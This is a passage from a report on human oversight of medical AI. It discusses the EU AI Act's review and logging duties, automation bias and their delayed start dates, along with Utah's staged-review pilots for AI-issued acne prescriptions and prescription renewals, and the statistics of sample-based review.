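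Article 14 does not require a system to estimate its uncertainty or to defer any case. Its strictest rule on review applies at every confidence level. If a system identifies someone by remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

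Article 14's definition of automation bias also leaves out one of the two effects found in the abstention experiment. It covers over-reliance on a system's output, which did occur when clinicians were shown wrong predictions. But clinicians also missed more disease when the system gave no prediction. A provider could warn users about over-reliance, as Article 14 requires, and still leave them unprepared for the effect of a missing prediction.

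The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals and other organisations that use a system ("deployers") to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to read each scan, but the article sets no minimum time. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. For many diseases, six months is too short to learn whether the reviewers were right. A cancer missed at screening, for example, may take a year or more to appear.

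Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly. The provider must make users aware of the bias, but its causes include workload and working habits, which the deployer controls. A developer cannot, for example, ensure that a hospital gives its doctor two minutes per scan.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment in July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. In the original Act, those products include medical devices, so much diagnostic software has until then to comply.

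### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has taken a different approach, in which physicians review every decision at first and fewer later on. In autumn 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. It serves adults only, does not cover severe acne, and can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

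1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review a sample of the prescriptions each week.

Deferral by uncertainty sends reviewers the doubtful cases for as long as the system is in use, whereas in the Nolla pilot the amount of review depends on how many patients the AI has already treated. This makes the workload easy to plan for, and a new camera cannot double it. But treating more patients does not alone make an AI safer. If physicians found no dangerous prescription among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 600 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.5%. Such limits may be acceptable for acne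 creams but would not be for cancer screening.

In another Utah pilot, Legion's system handles prescription renewals and passes a patient to a clinician at once if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania. Physicians review its first 250 decisions before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce requires an agreement rate above 98% in the first stage and above 99% in the second before review drops to monthly random samples.

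Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. An AI with exactly 96% agreement would have about a 3% chance of passing Legion's first test. The comparison is a little unfair, because two good dermatologists may choose different creams for the same patient, while a renewal is closer to a yes-or-no question.

Automation bias can also inflate agreement. Suppose an AI is wrong 4% of the time, and physicians who see its answer first accept half of its errors. Measured agreement is then 98%, and the AI's chance of passing the first test rises from 3% to 44%. Having physicians decide some cases before they see the AI's answer would reduce this problem.

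The state accepts little responsibility for the outcome. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says the state does not endorse Nolla's technology, makes the company responsible for monitoring it, and forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. The agreement leaves federal law in force, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal clearance and whether an AI may issue a first prescription.

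Unlike deferral by uncertainty, random sampling lets reviewers see cases the AI was confident about. A deferral system never shows them those cases, so its confident mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. But reviewers find mistakes slowly by random sampling. If physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and one in 100 is wrong, they will find a mistake about once every five weeks, after the patient has received the prescription.
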